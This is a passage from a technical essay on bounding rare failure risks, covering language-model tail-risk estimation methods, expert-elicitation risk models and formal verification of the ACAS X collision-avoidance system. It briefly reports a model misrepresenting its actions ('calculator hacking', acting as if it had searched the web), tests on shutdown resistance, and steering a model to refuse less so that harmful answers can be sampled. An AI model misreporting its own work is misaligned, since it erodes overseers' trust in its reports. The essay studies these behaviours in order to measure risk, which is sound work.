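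The one sound earlier method they found, published in 2019, divides the permitted error among the rounds, allowing up to half for the first, a quarter for the second, and so on. This is valid but wasteful, because later rounds need very wide intervals and the method treats each round as a new experiment although most of the data are the same. The original program also had a bug that prevented it from dividing the error properly.

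Kueffner and colleagues instead divide the permitted error among the state-action pairs and run one confidence sequence for each. Every new observation can then improve the bounds immediately. The program uses the current bounds to guide its sampling towards actions that might have the highest value, so it takes fewer samples from parts of the model that hardly affect the answer.

Their most effective variant uses a betting test on the whole distribution of next states to bound the average value after an action directly, rather than estimating individual transition probabilities. This is enough because value iteration uses only that average. The variant also avoids dividing the permitted error further among the possible next states, which matters most when an action can lead to many of them.

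The evaluation covered 20 methods on models from the PRISM suite and the practitioner's guides, for 320 combinations of model and method. Each combination had ten runs of up to 120 seconds. On average, the new variant needed 1.3 times as many samples as the best method on the same model, while the 2019 method needed 50 times as many, even after it was fixed and improved.

The paper summarises this as a 50-fold reduction, but the ratio between these two methods is about 38. Part of the gain comes from improvements to the old loop. Its best version, which divides the error differently and uses tighter intervals, scored 5.9, so the new variant needed between a quarter and a fifth as many samples as that version. These averages also depend on how runs that exceeded the time limit are treated. Kueffner and colleagues counted them as twice the worst result.

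The method assumes that the user knows which transitions are possible, though not necessarily their probabilities. Otherwise, the user must know a lower limit on every non-zero transition probability, so that enough samples can reveal all transitions. Without either kind of knowledge, no finite amount of data can guarantee whether a failure will ever happen. For example, an agent that hasn't leaked data in a million steps might still have a 10⁻⁹ probability of doing so at each step, which makes an eventual leak certain if it runs forever. Brázdil and colleagues had earlier obtained upper and lower bounds using only a minimum transition probability and limits on the numbers of states and actions, but Kueffner and colleagues call the number of samples required astronomical, even for toy examples.

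### Combining sampling confidence with a numerical bound

Suppose a learning method has a total permitted error of 5 per cent. With probability at least 95 per cent, all the true transition probabilities then lie within their intervals at the moment when testing stops. Let U be an upper bound on the maximal risk of the interval MDP, computed with a sound method and directed rounding. Whenever the intervals are correct,

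true maximal risk ≤ maximal risk of the interval MDP ≤ U

so the testers can state with 95 per cent confidence that the true maximal risk is at most U. In the four-state example, the interval MDP has a maximal risk of about 0.00183. If the numerical bound is within 0.00001 of this, the testers can claim a risk of at most 0.00184.

The numerical error makes U slightly larger but does not add to the 5 per cent probability of error, because a sound computation always gives a valid bound. Ordinary value iteration would invalidate the argument, because it gives only a lower bound on the interval MDP's maximal risk. If the argument also relies on a separate statistical estimate, such as how often a monitor detects a fault, the permitted error probabilities add up. Two statements with 95 per cent confidence each hold together with at least 90 per cent confidence, so testers who want 95 per cent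 overall could allow each statement an error probability of 2.5 per cent.

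## Estimates of AI risk beyond what tests can observe

Popular language models answer so many queries that a failure too rare to be seen in any practical test can still happen every day. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one query in ten million, and users send it 100 million queries a day. The expected number of dangerous answers is 10⁸ × 10⁻⁷ = 10 a day. If the queries are independent, the probability of a day without a dangerous answer is about e⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 22,000.

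If a model answers 100 million queries a day and one answer in 10 million is dangerous, testers who sample 10,000 queries from that traffic have a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing a dangerous answer. If they see none, the rule of three gives a 95 per cent upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴ on the rate of dangerous answers, which still allows 30,000 a day. Lowering the bound to 10⁻⁷ takes about 30 million queries with no dangerous answers.

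The expected number of failures differs from the probability of at least one failure. With a million queries a day and a one-in-a-million risk of failure per query, the expected number is 1 a day, but the probability of at least one failure that day is 63 per cent. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) equate the two in a footnote in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, which is accurate only when the expected number is much smaller than 1.

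An average failure rate also doesn't show how the risk is spread across queries. A rate of 10⁻⁷ could mean that every query has a one-in-ten-million chance of failing, or that one query in ten million always fails. Language models usually pick each word at random from a distribution, so a query that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one later. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the likeliest next word, it answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully. When it chose words at random and they sent each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent.

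### Rare outputs of small models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested four estimation methods on models small enough that they could measure the true probabilities. Each model had one, two or four layers, read a random string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and output the highest-scoring token. The rare event was the output of one particular token.

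They drew the input tokens independently from eight distributions, such as fragments of Python code or Spanish words. For each model and distribution, they ran 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion, to measure the true probabilities, and then chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could use about 65,000 model runs, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once in ordinary sampling.

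Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare event common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a model fails only if two particular words appear at the start of an input, each with probability 1 in 10,000, so the risk is 10⁻⁸. If testers raise both probabilities to ½, a quarter of the inputs cause a failure. Each failing input is 4 × 10⁻⁸ times as likely under the original distribution, so it counts as 4 × 10⁻⁸ of a failure. The average over all sampled inputs is ¼ × 4 × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁸, the correct risk.

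The difficulty is finding words that raise the target's score. Wu and Hilton's token-by-token method treats each position separately. It estimates how much each possible token would raise the score and makes the helpful ones more likely. Their random-walk method changes one token at a time and tends to keep changes that raise the score, so it can find tokens that help only in combination.

The other two methods extrapolate from activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. They don't need to find an input that causes the event. The better one works as follows.

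1. Run the model on 65,536 random inputs and record the activations just before the output.
2. Split each record into two parts that are uncorrelated across the inputs: the component along one direction, chosen for its effect on the target token, and everything else.
3. Combine every first part with every second part, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial records.
4. Report the share of these records that would produce the target token.

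Step 3 treats the two parts as independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent, especially at their extremes. If the event requires an extreme value in both parts, and each extreme has probability 10⁻⁴, the method gives 10⁻⁸. If the two extremes always occur together, the true probability is 10⁻⁴. Wu and Hilton found that extra samples improved this method only up to a point, which they attribute to the independence assumption. The fourth method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

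The table converts their average squared errors on a logarithmic scale into typical error factors. A value of 5 means that estimates were typically about five times too high or too low. The last row is a proxy for ordinary sampling.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, token by token | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
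| Recombined activations | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Bell curve | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Best constant guess | 13 | 14 | 14 |

These figures overstate how well the methods would work in practice. Many of the raw estimates were 0, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results before scoring them, using a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Someone assessing a real system would have no true probabilities to fit a curve to.

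*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) scored unadjusted estimates on the same models and input distributions. Importance sampling often returned 0 for the rarest tokens because it had found no input that produced them. Recombining activations avoided this but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens. The reference values for these tokens were also uncertain, since an event with probability 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a relative standard error of about 48 per cent.

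Parulekar and Liu's own method splits a rare event into stages, in this case activations that come closer and closer to producing the target token. If each of eight stages succeeds one time in ten, given success in the stage before, their joint probability is 10⁻⁸, and a few hundred samples per stage can estimate each factor. The method's estimates were less biased than those from recombined activations but varied more from token to token.

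Parulekar and Liu's method usually scored better when the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. Recombining activations scored better when underestimates were penalized much more, because its estimates tended to be too high. That tendency doesn't guarantee that any particular estimate is high enough. Parulekar and Liu state that their results are not certified bounds either, partly because their sampler may visit activations that no real text produces.

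Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation-based methods because importance sampling depends on finding a failing input, which may be impossible. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that produces a chosen code, yet treating the codes as random gives each a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), a successor from the same organisation, the Alignment Research Center, presents a method that uses no samples and beats sampling on wide, simple networks, but only before training.

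### Forecasts from the ten riskiest test queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate risk to larger numbers of queries. They start from each query's elicitation probability, the probability that a randomly generated answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be informative even if every answer in an ordinary test was harmless.

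1. Draw m test queries, usually 100 to 1,000, from the same distribution as the n queries expected in deployment.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
3. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
5. Extend the line until that share is 1/n, and convert the score at that point back into a probability. This is the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

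With a straight line, every tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent of p by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has p = 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third at each step, so the forecast is 10^(−2.67), or about 0.002, for 10,000 queries and 10^(−1.78), or about 0.017, for 100,000. If the riskiest query in 1,000 had p = 3 × 10⁻⁵ instead, the forecast for 100,000 would be about 0.003.

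The line comes from extreme-value theory. As samples grow, the largest values of many kinds of random quantity approach one of three standard distributions, and a straight line corresponds to the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues chose the line by analogy with how regularly language models improve with training, so the main support for it is how accurate the forecasts are.

In the main tests, the researchers asked two Claude models and their base models for instructions on 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They usually measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, because this takes far less computation than generating and judging many answers. They compared the Gumbel method with a baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table converts both methods' average errors into factors.

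| Forecast | Gumbel method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | 47 | 235 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 19 | 330 |

In the first row, using 1,000 test queries instead of 100 reduced the average error from a factor of about 105 to about 22. The Gumbel forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, and the baseline forecasts were too low in 72 per cent. When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 per cent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all settings, 72 per cent of the forecasts for the riskiest query were that close. If these are the same forecasts that had an average error of a factor of 47, the other 28 per cent must have missed by a factor of at least about 2,500 on average.

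Results were better in a second set of tests, where models with different system prompts answered multiple-choice questions about, for example, resisting shutdown. The average error was a factor of 1.15, or 1.5 when no test prompt had made the unwanted answer the more likely one. Many of these probabilities were probably high, which leaves less room for error measured as a factor.

The method gives no uncertainty range. Jones and colleagues tested it on simulated deployments of up to 500,000 queries and did not study what happens when users' queries change. They expect it to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But forecasting from 1,000 test queries to the 100 million in one day requires extrapolating over five powers of ten, and their tests covered at most three.

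### Follow-ups and a comparison with real traffic

The fixed sentences used by Jones and colleagues miss harmful answers that are worded differently. Angell and colleagues address this by applying importance sampling to a model's answers. They change the model's activations so that it refuses less often, sample answers from this unsafe version, and reweight each answer by its probability under the original model. On their benchmarks, the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of what counts as harmful.

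Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking rewording can change the risk enormously. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated risk rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³, although their direct checks used 10,000 samples, too few to confirm the smaller figure. They then predicted the worst risk among unseen queries quite accurately. However, they had split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random, so for most unseen queries the test set contained other rewordings of the same request.

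*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often prompts trigger extremely long answers. The method works through stages of increasing severity, needs only a model's answers, and can produce an estimate from as few as 200 evaluations. Eshra and colleagues tested it on 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompts come from an artificial distribution built from another model's tokens, so they describe the results as reference measures for comparing models. The results do not show how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

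Other groups have adapted the same statistical tools. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that the estimated failure rates of models with more than 99.9 per cent accuracy on a task differed by a factor of up to 2.4. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) presents a method that shifts computing effort between partly written answers. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as being at an early stage.

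OpenAI has compared forecasts of how often a model would misbehave with the rates seen after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next answer, and counted several kinds of misbehaviour. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the later rate in real traffic. For GPT-5.4, however, they were no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

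The worst forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments. They estimate that without these differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

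Even a perfect simulation is a form of direct sampling. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million (the chance is about 10 per cent).

### Why none of these estimates is an upper bound

Methods that use fewer samples than direct testing rely on assumptions about untested cases. Suppose one query in a million contains a phrase that makes the model fail nine times out of ten. At 100 million queries a day, this causes 90 failures. A test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1 per cent chance of including the phrase. If the test misses it, the ten highest scores, the fitted line and the forecast are the same as for a model without this weakness. Value iteration from below cannot always distinguish two systems either, but the known transition probabilities provide an upper bound in that case,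 whereas no comparable description of a language model's behaviour exists.

Importance sampling gives unbiased estimates, meaning that they are correct on average over many repetitions, but a single estimate can be far off. In the earlier example, suppose the model also fails on a second pair of words elsewhere in the input, and each word appears with probability 1 in 1,000. This pair adds a risk of 10⁻⁶, but the search has not found it. The estimate reflects this risk only if one of the 65,536 inputs contains the second pair and neither of the first two words, which happens about 1.6 per cent of the time. Such an input counts as about four failures, so the estimate is then about 6 × 10⁻⁵, roughly 60 times too high. Otherwise it stays near 10⁻⁸, roughly 100 times too low.

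This example allows a valid but weak confidence bound. Inputs that contain neither of the first two words are four times as likely under the original distribution as under the altered one. Failures that never appeared in the 65,536 inputs could therefore have a total probability of up to 4 × 3/65,536, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴. The same number of runs without failures from the original distribution would give a tighter bound of about 5 × 10⁻⁵.

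### Risk models that chain expert estimates

A harmful answer leads to actual harm only if someone acts on it, succeeds and causes damage. There are few or no past cases from which to estimate how often this happens. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that early AI risk models must therefore rely heavily on experts' estimates, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done for power plants.

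Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), at the organisation SaferAI, estimate risk scenario by scenario in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. For each one, they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the probability that every step of an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They first estimate these factors for attackers who don't use AI, then ask experts how the factors would change if a model reached a given score on chosen benchmarks.

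Experts give a most likely value and a range for each factor. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly draws a random value for each factor from distributions fitted to these estimates and multiplies the values together. The results form a distribution of annual damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this method to cyberattacks, compares human estimates with those of language models, and examines which factors contribute most to the uncertainty.

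Wisakanto and colleagues proposed a simpler formula in 2025 as part of a probabilistic risk assessment for AI. As Murray and colleagues report it, the probability of a harmful scenario is the product of three probabilities: that a capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm occurs if someone misuses it. Wisakanto and colleagues reasonably assign likelihoods to broad bands instead of giving precise figures.

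| Factor | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capability exists | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Someone misuses it | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Harm follows | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.000004 | 0.0004 | 0.04 |

The three factors are uncertain by 2, 10 and 5 times in each direction, so their product is uncertain by 2 × 10 × 5 = 100 times if all three are at their extremes together. That is unlikely if the errors are independent. In that case, if each range covers 90 per cent of an expert's belief and the belief follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90 per cent range for the product runs from about 0.00002 to 0.007. But errors are often not independent. An expert who underestimates attackers in one step may do so in the next, which widens the range back towards 100 times in each direction.

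The choice of summary also determines whether the estimate would meet a limit of 0.001. The central product is 0.0004, which is below the limit, but the high values raise the average of the distribution to about 0.0018 because they contribute most of it.

A simulation with a billion draws could compute that average to four digits, but the experts' range for misuse would still span a factor of 100. Better measurement helps little unless it reduces a large uncertainty. Learning the exact probability of the capability from a benchmark would reduce the uncertainty in the product only from a factor of 18 in each direction to about 17, while learning the exact probability of misuse would reduce it to about 6.

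Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on real harm from AI to validate such models, but they think ranges and simulation can still support claims with high confidence. However, the 95th percentile of the simulation's output is a believable upper limit only if the experts' ranges contain the truth as often as the experts say, and if no important scenario is missing.

Supporters of numerical estimates argue that companies already base release decisions on capability thresholds, which measure only a source of risk. Anyone who decides that a model is safe enough has judged the likelihood and size of the harm, even without writing that judgement down. An explicit estimate lets others see which factor they disagree about and compare the result with limits in other industries. People can also detect when it is wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in cyber damage and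 annual losses stay flat, its developers have to revise it, whereas a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is hard to refute.

This is a good argument for publishing the estimates with their full ranges, but not for treating the central figure as a bound. In the three-factor example, an honest report would state that the estimates do not show whether the risk is below 0.001, and that the probability of misuse is the factor most worth investigating.

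## A deployed case: aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS X is a family of systems that warn pilots when another aircraft is about to come dangerously close. Its designers used value iteration to compute the advice it gives. Europe now allows airliners to carry one version, ACAS Xa. Several groups have analysed the design with proofs, model checking and simulation, and their results show which approximations caused problems.

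The older system, TCAS, follows fixed rules that assume a standard response from pilots. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one pilot obeyed TCAS and the other obeyed an air traffic controller. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains that reversing the advice to the pilot who obeyed TCAS would have prevented the collision, but the rules did not allow it. ACAS X replaces the rules with a probabilistic model in which pilots may respond late or not at all.

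### How value iteration produces the advice

*Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (von Essen and Giannakopoulou, 2014) rebuilds the model from a design report, *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011). The model covers the 40 seconds before two aircraft on a collision course meet horizontally. Each state records their height difference, both climb rates, the latest advisory and whether the pilot is following it. An encounter counts as a near-collision if the aircraft are within 100 feet of each other vertically when they meet.

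1. Choose a grid of 21 height differences, 100 feet apart, and 21 climb rates for each aircraft, 250 feet per minute apart.
2. Assign a large cost to a near-collision and small costs to alerting the pilot, strengthening an advisory or reversing it.
3. Start at the moment when the aircraft meet and work backwards one second at a time. The cost of advisory a in state s with t seconds left is T_t(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s, a, s′) · min over a′ of T_{t−1}(s′, a′), where c(s, a) is the immediate cost.
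4. After 40 steps, store the costs of all advisories in all states as a table.

Because the encounter ends after 40 seconds, 40 steps give the model's exact costs, apart from rounding. The designers therefore needed no stopping rule, and the important errors come from the model. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that the optimisation takes about 10 minutes on a desktop computer and produces a table of about 300 MB.

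In flight, the software estimates the current state every second. That state usually lies between grid points, so the software interpolates by averaging the costs at the surrounding points, giving nearer points more weight. It then picks the advisory with the lowest average cost.

Calculating the table involves the same kind of averaging. If the aircraft would end up 130 feet apart vertically, the model treats this as 100 feet with probability 0.7 and 200 feet with probability 0.3. Since 100 feet counts as a near-collision and 200 feet does not, a miss by 130 feet counts as 70 per cent of a near-collision. Over all heights, this has the same effect as widening the danger zone from 200 feet to 300.

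The grid model also approximates random changes in climb rate. In the continuous model, these changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 180 feet per minute each second. The grid model allows only five outcomes. Either both aircraft keep their climb rates, or one aircraft's rate rises or falls by about 312 feet per minute. This preserves the average and the spread but removes all larger changes, which the bell curve would produce about 8 per cent of the time for each aircraft.

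The costs determine how much risk the system accepts to avoid disturbing pilots. Suppose a near-collision has a cost of 1,000 and an alert has a cost of 1. An alert that lowers the risk from 0.003 to 0.001 reduces the expected cost from 3 to 2, so the system issues it. An alert that lowers the risk from 0.0015 to 0.0008 would raise the expected cost from 1.5 to 1.8, so the system does not issue it, even though it would almost halve the risk.

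### A finer grid produced a riskier table

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou computed the probability of a near-collision under the original table, using finer grids than the designers had. They also simulated 38.8 million encounters without any grid. All encounters started close to a collision course, so the results do not measure the risk per flight.

| Method | Probability of a near-collision |
|---|---|
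| Grid with 41 values per variable | 4.85 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Grid with 101 climb rates and 201 heights | 2.90 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Simulation without a grid | 2.48 to 2.58 × 10⁻⁴ |

The coarser grid nearly doubled the estimated risk. Overestimating risk is the tolerable error in a safety claim, but von Essen and Giannakopoulou only observed this trend and did not prove that a coarse grid always overestimates.

They then computed new tables on finer grids, expecting fewer near-collisions. With the original costs, the new tables gave significantly more near-collisions and fewer alerts. The optimisation had worked correctly, since the total cost was lower. A likely explanation is that the coarse grid had counted some misses as partial collisions, which made the system more cautious than its costs implied. Reducing the numerical error would then have removed this unintended safety margin.

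When they also searched for new costs to suit each grid, near-collisions became about 15 per cent less likely than under the original table, and the other measures got no worse. Finer steps in height helped far more than finer steps in climb rate. One table was better than the original on every measure on one grid, but issued slightly more alerts than the original on a finer grid. They therefore recommend simulation for the final comparison between tables.

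The assumption about pilots had a much larger effect than the grid. In the model, a pilot who has not yet responded to a first advisory to climb or descend starts to follow it with probability 1/6 each second. From the worst starting state, the probability of a near-collision was 6.92 × 10⁻⁴. When the pilot always responds immediately, it was 2.30 × 10⁻⁸, about 30,000 times lower. Using a range of response probabilities, as in an interval MDP, would show this dependence, which a single risk figure hides.

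Model checking also showed that if both aircraft are flying level within 100 feet of the same height, the table gives no advice during roughly the last 12 seconds before a collision. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou attribute this to the costs. From the worst starting state, the probability of reaching such a situation was only 0.3 per cent. Kochenderfer and colleagues describe a similar effect in a simplified example where pilots always take exactly five seconds to respond. An alert in the last five seconds then has a cost but no benefit, so the "optimal" system never issues one, although a real pilot might respond in time.

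### Where the advice differed from a proof

Model checking averages over the random behaviour in the model. To find out which advice is guaranteed to be safe, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) instead used a hybrid-system model in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. The model combines equations for continuous motion with discrete decisions, such as issuing an advisory. They worked with the ACAS X developers on a more recent version of the table. They assumed that neither aircraft turns, that the intruder's climb rate stays constant and that the pilot follows the advice with at least a stated acceleration.

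For each advisory, they derived a formula for the positions from which it prevents a near-collision, defined here as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They proved the formula correct with the theorem prover KeYmaera. Checking a table entry against the formula takes only simple arithmetic, so they could check the advice at all 648.6 billion combinations of grid values.

With a pilot delay of three seconds, about 15 billion of these points (2.3 per cent) were counterexamples, where the table's advice was not provably safe but some other advice was. The remaining 97.7 per cent includes points where no advice was provably safe, so it is not the share of safe advice.

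One counterexample can be checked by hand. The pilot's aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and an intruder 1,200 feet above is descending at the same rate. They will meet horizontally in about 22 seconds. If both hold their rates, the pilot's aircraft will be about 1,000 feet above the intruder by then. But the table's advice is not to climb. If the pilot follows it, the aircraft levels off after gaining about 155 feet, while the intruder descends to about 89 feet above the pilot's starting height. They pass less than 70 feet apart vertically, so the advice creates a near-collision. Jeannin and colleagues found that inaccurate estimates of the horizontal timing were a major cause, and the developers began to improve them.

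The 2.3 per cent is not the probability of bad advice in flight, because the grid has more points in dangerous areas and many of its combinations may hardly ever occur. The proof also assumes that the pilot keeps following the same advisory, but ACAS X can correct its advice a second later. Jeannin and colleagues therefore expect some of the counterexamples to be false alarms.

Their check could also miss errors, because it covered only grid points. Interpolation can select advice between two grid points that neither point recommends. A made-up example with one variable shows how:

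| Position relative to the intruder | Cost of climbing | Cost of descending | Cost of levelling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid point above | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Grid point below | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Halfway, by interpolation | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Halfway between the grid points, levelling off has the lowest interpolated cost, 4. But the aircraft is then at the intruder's height, where levelling off could be the worst choice. The interpolated cost doesn't reflect this danger because it is absent at both grid points.

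Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) extended the proof to advice that changes during an encounter. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) removed the severe restrictions that earlier analyses had placed on the intruder's movements.

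### Proving single properties of neural networks

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Tables of this kind can become very large when they cover many variables (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016, *Policy compression for aircraft collision avoidance systems*). An early prototype therefore replaced the table with 45 small neural networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft reach the same height. This reduced the table's size by a factor of 1,000, but it added a further approximation because the networks reproduce the table's costs only roughly.

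The networks consist of units that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Each unit therefore has two linear cases, and a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases. *Reluplex* (2017) presented a solver that avoids checking them all. It encodes the network and the property as linear constraints, temporarily allows units to have inconsistent inputs and outputs, and repairs the inconsistencies one by one, considering a unit's two cases separately only when necessary. The solver could prove properties of networks ten times as large as earlier methods could handle, though its proofs are subject to the rounding errors that affect verifiers of this kind.

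One of the properties is that the network commands a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. This is an open-loop property, meaning it covers a single run of the network and not how the aircraft moves afterwards. A closed-loop property covers the whole encounter, in which each command changes the aircraft's position and so affects the next command.

A controller could satisfy the property every time and still let the aircraft hit an intruder. Suppose it alternates each second between left and right turns of the same size. It always commands a turn when an intruder is directly ahead, as the property requires, but the aircraft flies almost straight on because the turns nearly cancel out.

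### Collisions in the complete system

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) tests the prototype's closed-loop behaviour. It assumes favourable conditions, with perfect sensors, immediate obedience to every command, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. It searches backwards from collisions.

1. Divide all possible near-collisions into small groups of states.
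2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Round these earlier positions, speeds and headings to a grid, run the networks on them, and keep those for which the networks give the command that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active.

If the search reaches that distance, it has found a path from a normal starting position to a near-collision. Because the rounding could have created this path, Bak and Tran replay it with unrounded inputs. If the near-collision disappears, they make the grid finer and search again.

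Bak and Tran divided the near-collisions into 1,267,200 groups, and the search usually found a real counterexample in less than a minute. In one, the networks commanded a turn as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but the slow aircraft still collided with it. In another, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In a third, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but opposite extremes of the network's input. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause.

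Safety could be proved only for a narrower range of conditions, with the aircraft's own speed between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. In that range, the search covered 3.7 million groups in about 32 minutes and found no path to a collision. The proof applies to a version of the system that rounds its inputs to the grid. The original system still had a collision at 964 feet per second.

Random simulation was much less effective at finding these cases. For encounters that started at different altitudes, Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations and found an average of 0.07 near-collisions per batch, so at least 93 batches must have found none. By the rule of three, a batch with none puts the risk below 2 in a million with 95 per cent confidence. This bound would be correct for encounters drawn at random in the same way, but some specific encounters would still end in a collision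 every time.

*Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which extends the solver to image-recognition networks, still cites the proofs of single properties for ACAS Xu as a sign that the technique has potential for real-world networks. That is a reasonable claim about the size of network the solver can handle, but the same networks steered aircraft into collisions.

### The evidence behind approval

The prototype's collisions do not show that ACAS Xa, the approved airliner version, is unsafe, because ACAS Xa uses a table and advises only climbs and descents. Its approval relied heavily on simulation with encounter models, which are statistical descriptions of how aircraft behave when they come close together. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) trace these models to the 1980s. Early ones used a few thousand recorded encounters, and a later one used 427,367 from 134 radar sites.

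In the designers' own simulations, aircraft with ACAS X had 4.8 per cent as many near-collisions as aircraft with no system, compared with 9.0 per cent for TCAS. However, ACAS X issued over a third more advisories than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways. Kochenderfer and colleagues explain that the model used to compute the table did not include such approaches.

EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, later simulated close encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. According to its *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022), ACAS Xa was 16 to 24 per cent safer than TCAS when pilots followed the advice, and about 47 per cent safer when one pilot did not. ACAS Xa also issued about 60 per cent fewer advisories to manoeuvre. However, TCAS was slightly safer between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both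 aircraft carried a collision-avoidance system.

The encounter model behind these simulations used just over 12 million hours of radar data, so there were about 2,500 simulated hours for every recorded one. More simulation reduces the random error in the results, but it can't add behaviour that the model lacks. EUROCONTROL recommended accepting ACAS Xa and monitoring it in service to detect risks missing from the simulated encounters.

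In February 2025 the European Union changed its rules so that large aeroplanes may carry ACAS Xa instead of TCAS. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) notes that Europe had not yet approved the other ACAS X variants. According to a 2026 commentary republished by the International Federation of Airworthiness, ACAS X has also entered US airspace. Near-collisions are so rare that it will take years of flights to confirm the simulated improvement.

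Analysts of ACAS X had advantages that few assessors of AI systems have. The physics of flight is well understood, a near-collision has an exact geometric definition, and decades of radar data show how pilots behave. The size of the grid errors in ACAS X is therefore a poor guide to the size of the errors in a risk model for AI. The gap between open-loop and closed-loop safety, however, can arise wherever a system's outputs affect its later inputs. An AI agent that edits files and then reads them back has such a loop, so proving each action safe separately would not prove that the whole task is safe.

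## What AI deployment decisions now require of a risk estimate

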